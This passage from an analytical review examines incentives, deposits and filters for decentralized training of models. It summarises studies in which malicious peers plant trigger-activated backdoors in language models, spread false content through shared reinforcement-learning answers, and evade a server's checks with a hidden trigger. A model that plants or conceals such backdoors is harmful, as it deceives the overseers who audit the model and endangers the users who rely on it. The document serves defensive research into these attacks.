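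If Dare's account is accurate, one person could cut off the pay for an entire training run without interfering with Gauntlet or Yuma consensus. Peers would still be scored correctly but would no longer earn money. Even if the account is wrong, the dispute reduced the value of every participant's earnings, as TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours and then recovered to $294.

### IOTA: repeating some of the work

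Gauntlet requires every peer to hold the whole model, which explains the eight B200s. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) describes another Bittensor subnet, in which each peer holds only a few layers. A central orchestrator assigns the layers, decides when peers should merge their work and records everything they exchange. The researchers chose this over a peer-to-peer design so that they could monitor all interactions.

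A validator secretly picks a peer, repeats part of its training and checks that its own results are close to the peer's. The peer then earns a fixed amount for every batch on which it has completed the backward pass, the part of a training step that computes the gradients. Unlike in Gauntlet, peers can't earn more by finding a better method, because the validator has to be able to reproduce their work.

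IOTA has two peers calculate each average so that it can catch false ones. If 50 peers hold the same layers, the system divides the parameters into 1,225 pieces, one for each possible pair. A peer that returns false values disagrees with nearly all of its partners. In an illustration with 50 peers, the ten cheats were easy to pick out.

Ten colluding peers would share 45 of the 1,225 pieces, or 3.7%, and could agree on false values for those. Quinque and colleagues argue that collusion won't work because each peer knows only its own assignments, but colluders could compare their assignments.

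The IOTA paper also proposes CLASP, a method for finding peers that damage the model. The orchestrator sends each training example through a random series of peers and records the final loss. A peer that corrupts its results will have a higher average loss across the examples it handled. This worked in a toy simulation with five layers of five peers, where a malicious peer raised the loss by 10%. The simulation used random numbers in place of a real model and assumed that peers in different layers don't collude. IOTA's first release did not include CLASP.

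### grail-v0 and INTELLECT-2: paying for answers

A central trainer can also keep control of the model and pay outside peers only to generate training data. In Templar Research's *grail-v0*, peers use a language model to answer mathematics problems, and the trainer then uses reinforcement learning to make the model more likely to give good answers. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 also bought answers from outside peers and used TOPLOC to check which model had written them. Templar Research cites INTELLECT-2's finding that writing the answers took about four times as much computation as training on them, so outside peers could do most of the computation.

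Scoring is easier here because the problems have known solutions, so a validator can check whether an answer is right. The validator mainly has to make sure that the peer used the prescribed model. As evidence, the peer sends a four-byte fingerprint of the model's internal activations at each of 16 positions in the text. Templar Research calculates that nobody could realistically guess all 16 fingerprints.

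Early in the deployment, some peers had a smaller model write the text and ran the right model only over the result, a loophole that TOPLOC also has. Others altered the first few words of an answer to give away the solution. The answers became very short, because a model that already has the solution doesn't need to work it out.

Templar Research responded with a second test, which checks the probability that the prescribed model assigns to each word. Text from a smaller model contains more words to which the larger one gives a very low probability. The test sometimes flags honest answers, so the validator bans a peer only if many of its answers fail. The developers say they can't yet rule out attacks that use speculative decoding, a technique in which a small model drafts text for a larger one.

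The trainer uses the answers while they are still being checked, so a trusted peer that starts cheating can affect about six minutes of training. This caused no instability in the developers' experiments. After 100 rounds, the score of a model with 1.5 billion parameters on a standard set of competition problems had risen from 12.7% to 47.6%. A similar run without outside peers did about as well, though Templar Research compared only one run of each.

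Payments in grail-v0 rise with the fourth power of the number of valid answers. A peer that splits its work equally between two names therefore earns about an eighth as much, which is a much stronger deterrent than Gauntlet's squaring. The rule also puts small participants at a large disadvantage. One ordinary data-centre processor with the standard software produced about 128 answers per round, while the top peer produced more than 7,000. On those figures, the top peer earned about nine million times as much.

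### Agora: checking machines before they join

In July, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) reported a more accessible run in *Agora*. They work at Pluralis Research, which also developed the unextractable models described earlier. Over 40 days, 330 machines from outside contributors helped to train a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. Most had consumer graphics processors and home-style internet connections, and machines joined 669 times and left 607 times during the run. For the same computing power, the run processed 63% as many tokens as a data centre would have.

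Avraham and colleagues call the run permissionless, but also write that it "was not decentralized". A service called the Authorizer controls which machines may join. It can test their speed and connection, and it checks that their software is unmodified. It gives each admitted machine a signed credential, which other peers can verify without contacting the Authorizer. Credentials expire after a short time, so Pluralis can remove a participant by not renewing its credential.

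Pluralis also ran the first and last of the model's seven stages on its own machines, and only its machines did the averaging. If a contributor did the averaging and left halfway through, every peer in that stage would lose part of the result. Using only its own machines for averaging also prevented contributors from sending back a false average.

Contributors can still send false parameters to be averaged. The average weights each machine's parameters by the number of examples it has processed, and the machine keeps that count itself. Agora therefore depends heavily on the check that the software is unmodified, which is hard to secure because the participant controls the machine it runs on. In fault-tolerance tests, Avraham and colleagues shut machines down in the middle of an average and training continued with little disruption, but a machine that stays online and sends false values is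 harder to deal with.

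## Whether payments and filters stop someone who wants to do harm

Payments can deter a contributor who sends false values to save electricity, but they may have no effect on one who wants the model to fail and is willing to lose money to make that happen. Robust aggregation can limit the damage from a few saboteurs, but it fails if most peers find it profitable to cheat. The natural plan is to use both, so that payments keep nearly everyone honest and robust aggregation only has to handle the few who don't respond to money.

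### Incentives for most peers and a limit on the rest

*BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) plans for both malicious and selfish participants in a service where computers store backups for one another. BAR stands for Byzantine (faulty or malicious), altruistic and rational (self-interested). Defences against Byzantine machines usually assume a limit on their number. Aiyer and colleagues objected that no such limit is believable if it has to cover every owner who could gain by cheating. A theory that covers only selfish participants isn't enough either, because one broken machine could disrupt the whole service.

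Their protocols work if at most (n − 2)/3 of the n machines are Byzantine, even if all the others are selfish. One of their intended user groups was 50 non-profit organisations. Of these, 16 could be Byzantine, and the other 34 would need no goodwill at all. Any altruists would be a bonus. (*BAR Nash Equilibrium and Application to Blockchain Design* also counts participants as altruistic if they are unable to change their software, which probably describes many volunteers.)

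A saboteur counts towards the limit of 16, even if it weighs its costs carefully. People who collude for profit also count, because the analysis assumes that rational participants act alone. A company that secretly owned 20 of the 50 machines would exceed the limit even if it only wanted money.

The incentives work best when misconduct can be proved. If a machine signs a promise to store a file and later signs a reply with the wrong contents, anyone can see that it cheated. A failure to reply is harder to prove, so machines refuse to serve a partner that hasn't sent what it owes, and can give a late partner extra work. In a test, the backup service copied 100 megabytes to ten machines in under four minutes and guaranteed that the owner could recover the data even if three of the machines failed.

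The service still needs a trusted authority to decide who may join and to link each cryptographic key to a real member. This makes the limit on Byzantine machines plausible and lets the group punish a cheat outside the system, for example with a contractual penalty. Aiyer and colleagues say they did not design the service for networks that anyone can join.

Training a model is also harder to police than storing a file. A returned file can be checked for an exact match with the original, but an unusual update may come from an honest peer with unusual data.

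### Equilibria that survive collusion and sabotage

A Nash equilibrium guarantees only that no participant can gain by changing strategy alone. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Halpern, 2008) describes a stronger standard that Halpern had developed with co-authors. A set of strategies is *k-resilient* if no group of up to k participants can gain by breaking the rules together. It is *t-immune* if nothing that up to t participants do can make those who follow the rules worse off. A set with both properties is (k, t)-robust. A Nash equilibrium is (1, 0)-robust.

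Halpern illustrates the difference with people at a bargaining table. If everyone stays, each gets 2. Anyone who leaves gets 1, and those who remain then get 0. No group gains by leaving, so staying is k-resilient for every k. But it isn't 1-immune, because a single person who leaves, despite losing by it, cuts everyone else's payoff to 0.

Payments between neighbours can fail in the same way. Chen and Wang's scheme charges the neighbour whose model's movement changes more from one round to the next. The liar who joins the line of peers holding 1, 2 and 3 and repeats 98 is charged nothing, because its model never moves. Under plain gossip, its honest neighbour jumps from 3 to about 34 and then 45, and owes the liar about 436 times the payment rate. With a clipping radius of 1, the neighbour would stay at 3 during those rounds and owe nothing, so in this example the filter protects the payment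 scheme.

Robust aggregation usually provides a weaker guarantee than t-immunity. Honest peers still end up with a worse model when saboteurs take part, but the aggregation rule limits how much worse.

Many games have no (k, t)-robust equilibrium, but some do if participants can use a mediator, meaning a trusted third party. Halpern reports when they can replace the mediator by exchanging messages. Suppose a group of n hospitals wants protection against two members who collude for profit (k = 2) and two saboteurs (t = 2):

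| What the hospitals have | Condition | Hospitals needed |
|---|---|---|
| Only messages to each other | n > 3k + 3t | 13 |
| Known payoffs, and a way to make everyone worse off as punishment | n > 2k + 3t | 11 |
| Cryptography | n > k + 3t | 9 |
| Cryptography and certified keys | n > k + t | 5 |

In the last two rows, the replacement is approximate, and participants may still gain a small amount by cheating. Ten hospitals are enough only in those two rows, and the last row also requires someone to certify the keys.

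The standard definition is also too weak when participants can pay each other. According to *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (2007), it rules out only schemes from which every colluder gains, while a stricter version rules out any scheme from which even one colluder gains. A network with payments needs the stricter version because if one colluder gains 10 coins and another loses 1, the winner can compensate the loser.

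These results let peers reproduce what a mediator does, but not improve on it. If a server's calculation would not detect a backdoor, ten hospitals that jointly carry out the same calculation will not detect it either.

Selfish, or "rational", participants are often easier to tolerate than Byzantine ones. *ZLB, a Blockchain Tolerating Colluding Majorities* (2023) cites a protocol for agreeing on a shared record among n participants, of whom k are rational and t are Byzantine. It works if n is greater than both 3k/2 + 3t and 2(k + t). With 100 participants, 10 of them Byzantine, it can tolerate up to 39 rational ones. But this guarantee relies on an estimate of how much the rational participants could gain from causing a disagreement, and it doesn't cover participants who always want to cause one.

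### How large a deposit has to be

Some saboteurs care about costs. *Building Regular Registers with Rational Malicious Servers and Anonymous Clients* (2017) considers "rational malicious" servers, which gain when the protocol fails, whereas the rational participants in the BAR model gain by saving effort. A deposit can, in principle, deter both.

Suppose a peer saves c by cheating, the network catches it with probability p, and it then loses its stake S. Ignoring lost rewards, cheating doesn't pay if

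pS > c

To deter an outsider who gains V from sabotage, pS must exceed V, where p is the chance of being caught and S is the stake lost. If p = 0.1, deterring a peer that would save 10 coins by skipping work takes a stake above 100 coins. If a backdoor is worth 100,000 coins to an attacker, the stake has to be above 1,000,000.

Lost rewards help much only with the lazy peer. If being caught also costs a peer 50 coins in future earnings, a stake above 50 coins is enough to stop it from skipping work. The stake needed to deter the saboteur falls only to 999,950 coins.

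The network can't tell in advance who has an outside interest in a backdoor, so every peer would have to deposit more than a million coins. Suppose an honest peer expects to earn a profit of 20 coins over the whole run, and has a 0.1% chance of losing its deposit through a false accusation. With a deposit of 1,000,000 coins, its expected loss is 1,000 coins, so it would not join.

The largest stake this peer would accept is 20/0.001 = 20,000 coins. With p = 0.1, that stake deters sabotage worth up to 2,000 coins. In general, if r is the honest profit and q the chance of a false conviction, a stake can deter sabotage worth at most pr/q. More accurate detection raises this limit, but demanding a larger stake doesn't.

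A designer can estimate c from the price of electricity and computer time, but has no similar way to estimate V. The relevant p is the chance of catching the attacker before it gets its deposit back, but a backdoor may go unnoticed until somebody uses it, perhaps long after training has ended.

### Three schemes and who detects misconduct

Three recent schemes come with proofs that honesty pays, but each proof is about a different kind of cheat.

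*SettleFL* (Liang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) addresses the risk of cheating by the server, which combines the updates and decides what each participant has earned. After every round, the server publishes a hash of the reward table on a blockchain and sends participants a signed message that they can check against the hash. A participant who finds a discrepancy can challenge the server, which loses a deposit if it can't prove that the table is correct. The main condition for keeping the server honest is that the bounty for a successful challenge exceeds the transaction fee for making one.

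A weakness of the proof is that it counts the bounty as income for honest participants even when the server is honest. Checking an honest server costs a little and earns nothing, so each participant may leave it to the others. If they all do, the server can cheat. A second version of SettleFL avoids this by attaching a cryptographic proof to every round.

SettleFL costs only about $4 for 50 rounds of rewards, but it relies on another method to score updates. It would therefore pay a saboteur with a high score as reliably as anyone else.

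*D2M* (Srivastava, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a marketplace in which a buyer pays for a model and sellers train it on their own data. Randomly chosen compute nodes, rather than a single server, combine the sellers' updates. Each node publishes a hash of its result, so the other nodes detect a false one. If too few nodes agree, a larger group repeats the work. Sellers share 70% of the buyer's money and compute nodes share 30%.

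The proof considers a seller who bribes compute nodes to overstate the quality of its data. Honesty pays if

β(q′ − q)A ≤ uB

where A is the money for sellers, B the money for compute nodes, q and q′ the true and overstated quality, β the chance that the bribery succeeds, and u the chance that a corrupt node loses its pay.

Suppose a buyer pays 1,000 coins, so that A = 700 and B = 300, and there are 50 compute nodes. Overstating quality as 0.8 instead of 0.2 would earn the seller 420 coins, so it could offer each node a bribe of at most 8.40 coins. With u = 0.5, a node that takes the bribe risks losing half of its 6 coins of pay. If β is 1% and the seller pays only on success, the bribe would have to exceed 300 coins to be worth that risk, which is more than the seller can afford. But an outsider who values a backdoor at 100,000 coins could offer each node up to 2,000.

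The third scheme relies on a server with private test data. In *A Bayesian Incentive Mechanism for Poison-Resilient Federated Learning* (Commey, Sarpong and colleagues, 2025), the server tests each participant's model on 200 examples. If the loss is below a threshold, the server pays a reward R and includes the model in the average. Otherwise it pays nothing and discards the model.

Taking part costs C and passing the filter earns a reward R, so a participant, honest or not, profits on average only if its chance of passing is above C/R. With Commey and colleagues' values of R = 10 and C = 2, a poisoner loses money if its chance is below 20%. But a saboteur who also gains 100,000 when a poisoned model gets through would profit with a chance of only about 1 in 50,000.

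In the experiments, half of the 100 participants trained on wrong labels, and accuracy on MNIST with the filter was still 96.7%. Plain averaging reached 43.5%, and Krum, a rule that keeps only the update closest to its nearest neighbours, reached 81.6%. The poisoners kept attacking even though each failed attempt cost them 2 coins. The filter worked against wrong labels, but the experiments provide little evidence about whether payments would deter anyone.

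Commey and colleagues also set a generous loss threshold of 2.5. A model that gives all ten digits equal probability has a loss of about 2.3 under the usual cross-entropy measure, so a free rider could submit a model that has learned nothing and collect the reward.

| | SettleFL | D2M | Bayesian mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who might cheat? | The server that sets rewards | Sellers and compute nodes | Participants who train |
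| Who detects it? | Participants | Other compute nodes | The server |
| When is honesty the better choice? | The bounty exceeds the fee for a challenge | No bribe suits both a seller and a compute node | Poisoned models rarely pass the test |
| What about a saboteur with outside gains? | Not covered | Can outbid the seller | Needs only a tiny chance of success |

### Attacks that leave ordinary performance intact

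A test of overall quality, such as Commey and colleagues' loss threshold, can catch wrong labels because they make the model worse at its main task. Three studies of language models tried attacks that avoid this drop in performance.

*Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) studied reinforcement learning without a server. Each peer's model writes answers to mathematics or programming problems, which the peers share. Every peer then scores all the answers by a fixed rule, mainly whether the final result is correct, and trains its own model to favour those that score higher. In the main tests, one of four peers was malicious. It shared answers that received full marks but contained unwanted content, and the honest peers' models learned to produce that content.

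Each of the four attacks had a different goal. The first inserted an irrelevant phrase, which appeared in nearly all of the honest models' answers within about 40 rounds. The second spread a false piece of arithmetic, which reached about 90% of the answers it was meant to affect. The third got an unwanted software library into more than half of the programs. The fourth made honest models write more than twice as much as before, which would make them more expensive to run. Keeping the correct results secret from participants didn't prevent either of the two attacks retested this way.

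They also tested two defences. One runs the shared model over each answer and rejects text that the model would have been unlikely to write. It stopped the phrase and the software library, but not the false arithmetic. The other asks a separate, larger language model to judge each answer. It stopped the same two attacks. The false arithmetic spread at first, but the honest models unlearned it after about 50 rounds. Neither defence stopped the overlong answers, which were correct and came from the model itself. A length limit would help, but it could also cut off honest answers to hard problems. None of the attackers tried to fool the judge, and one that did might do better.

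In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) studied pipeline parallelism. They divided a model with about one billion parameters into four stages, one per peer, and fine-tuned it on financial text. No server checked the stages. The attacker controlled only the second one, so it could see neither the training text nor the model's answers. It prepared a harmful change to its own layers in advance and introduced it during training.

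The finished model answered 94% of unsafe requests when they included the trigger, compared with about 20% for a model fine-tuned without an attack. The attacked model's loss on the financial text barely changed. After further safety training, the trigger still worked on more than 60% of unsafe requests. Ersoy and colleagues tested only one small model and did not try any defences.

Robust aggregation can't help when only one peer holds each stage. If several peers hold copies of the same stage, others can compare their outputs. *SENTINEL* (2026) does this kind of checking on 128 machines and assumes that fewer than half of the peers at any stage are malicious. It targets attacks that disrupt training, which are easier to notice than a backdoor. Random audits could also catch a peer that changes its layers in ways the rules forbid. But a peer that does so in only ten steps goes undetected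 about 60% of the time if auditors recompute 5% of all steps.

The system in *Ghost in the Cloud* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) did include a server, which ran two checks. It rejected updates that made the model worse at its ordinary tasks, and it tested whether each uploaded model would answer harmful requests. These checks stopped simple attacks, but a single participant could get past them by using a trigger to hide the harmful behaviour and training its model to keep performing well. This attack succeeded 80% of the time, with a detection rate of 7%. Tang and colleagues tested it on Llama, Qwen and Mistral models.

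This weakens the case for relying on a trusted server, because the server in this study did what sceptics of decentralization want a server to do and still missed most of the attacks. The low detection rate also makes deterrence expensive. If the chance of catching a saboteur were 7%, deterring a backdoor worth 100,000 coins would require a stake of more than 1.4 million coins.

A server can instead look for signs of tampering in the updates. *Safe-FedLLM* (2026) checks the small set of extra parameters that each participant trains. When 30% of participants were malicious, it filtered out harmful updates effectively on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and training took 3.2% longer.

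### How a saboteur can earn a good score

A score based on average loss can reward a peer that plants a backdoor. Suppose an update would get a LossScore of 0.003 in Gauntlet, but the peer adds a backdoor that raises the loss by 5 on any passage containing the trigger. If one test passage in a million contains the trigger, the backdoor adds 0.000005 to the average loss, and the score falls only to 0.002995.

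The saboteur can easily make up the difference in score by training on slightly more text than its competitors. Its high score then earns it more pay and gets its update into the model, so the network helps finance the attack. Testing on a larger sample of ordinary text wouldn't help much, because the trigger would be just as rare in it.

Single answers can cause a similar problem in reinforcement learning. In the method that Blagoev and colleagues studied, an answer's training signal is its reward minus the average reward for the same problem, divided by the standard deviation. Suppose 3 of 12 answers are correct and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets a signal of about 1.7. That signal applies to every word in the answer, so if a correct answer contains a harmful sentence, training reinforces that sentence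 as strongly as the correct reasoning around it.

Scoring every word separately would avoid this, but Blagoev and colleagues consider it impractical because the judge would already have to be very good at the task. They also tried having the models being trained judge the answers. This worked poorly because a model earned the most reward by accepting everything and had no information about which answers were malicious.

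### When the filter decides who gets paid

If a network pays only for updates that pass its filter, an honest peer whose updates the filter discards earns nothing. A hospital with the only cases of a rare disease may leave the network for that reason.

Suppose such a hospital passes Commey and colleagues' test 10% of the time. With a reward of 10 coins and a cost of 2, it loses 1 coin per round on average. A reward of 25 would give it a small profit, but a poisoner would then make money if it passed more than 8% of the time, rather than the 20% needed with a reward of 10. Payments based on the filter can't reward an unusual hospital without equally rewarding a poisoner that passes as often.

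In the experiments, honest participants earned between 7.56 and 7.79 coins per round out of a possible 8, so about 2% to 4% of their updates failed the test. These are averages, and a few participants could have failed much more often.

Filtering becomes harder when honest outliers leave, because malicious peers then make up a larger share of the group. If two of ten hospitals are malicious and three honest ones with unusual data drop out, the malicious share rises from 20% to 29%. A rule that tolerates up to a quarter malicious peers would lose its guarantee. The unusual hospitals might instead stay and remove their rare cases from training to get paid, and the model would lose the same information.

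D2M partly avoids this problem. It regularly estimates how much each seller's update improves the model and picks useful sellers more often. Krum then chooses one update from those picked, but D2M pays sellers according to how often it picks them, whether or not Krum uses their updates. A seller with unusual but useful data can therefore still earn money, but a saboteur also gets paid whenever D2M picks it.

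Filters can also remove the unusual contributions that are most useful for training. Blagoev and colleagues considered discarding answers with outlying rewards, as some defences discard outlying updates. They rejected the idea because a model that is just starting to learn a task gets few answers right, and the filter could remove the correct answers it learns from.

Fining peers when a filter rejects their answers is riskier than withholding pay. The judge in Blagoev and colleagues' tests accepted only about 75% of correct, honest solutions. If each rejection cost 10 coins, a peer who submitted only such solutions would lose about 2.5 coins per answer on average. A larger judge accepted 96% of the honest solutions, but it also accepted 37% of the answers with the irrelevant phrase, compared with about 4% for the smaller judge.

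A network could instead use the filter only to limit influence, and take deposits only on firmer evidence, such as two contradictory signed messages or a calculation that gave a different result when others repeated it. Honest peers with unusual data could then lose some influence and perhaps some pay, but not their deposits. However, a saboteur that did every calculation correctly on poisoned data would also keep its deposit.

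### Which combinations researchers have tested

| Combination | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Incentives and a limit on Byzantine machines | A working backup service, but no machine learning |
| Clipping, random audits and bans (Gorbunov and colleagues) | Training with known attackers, but no payments |
| Scores, payments and rescaled updates (Gauntlet) | Open training runs with real money, but no staged attack |
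| Filtering, repeated calculation and payments (D2M) | Small image models with simulated attackers |
| A server's private test and payments (Commey and colleagues) | Small image models with simulated attackers who used wrong labels |
| Bounties for exposing a server that underpays (SettleFL) | Trial on a public test version of Ethereum, with scoring left out |
| Payments between neighbours and robust gossip | Only proposed |
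| Deposits large enough to deter a backdoor | Only arithmetic |

D2M's tests give the best evidence that its technical defences work better together. Accuracy fell by less than 3% when up to 30% of the compute nodes were malicious. Without the filter, accuracy on CIFAR-10 swung between 10% and 55% once more than 30% of the nodes were malicious. Without the repeated calculation, training on CIFAR-10 failed to converge. But the malicious nodes sent random or outdated results, which are much easier to detect than a backdoor.

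The simulated attackers in D2M and in Commey and colleagues' experiments also followed a fixed script, so their behaviour didn't depend on what they could earn. To test deterrence, researchers would have to let participants choose between honest work and sabotage, and pay them for a backdoor that survives. Blagoev and colleagues knew of no active decentralized reinforcement-learning system that paid its participants.
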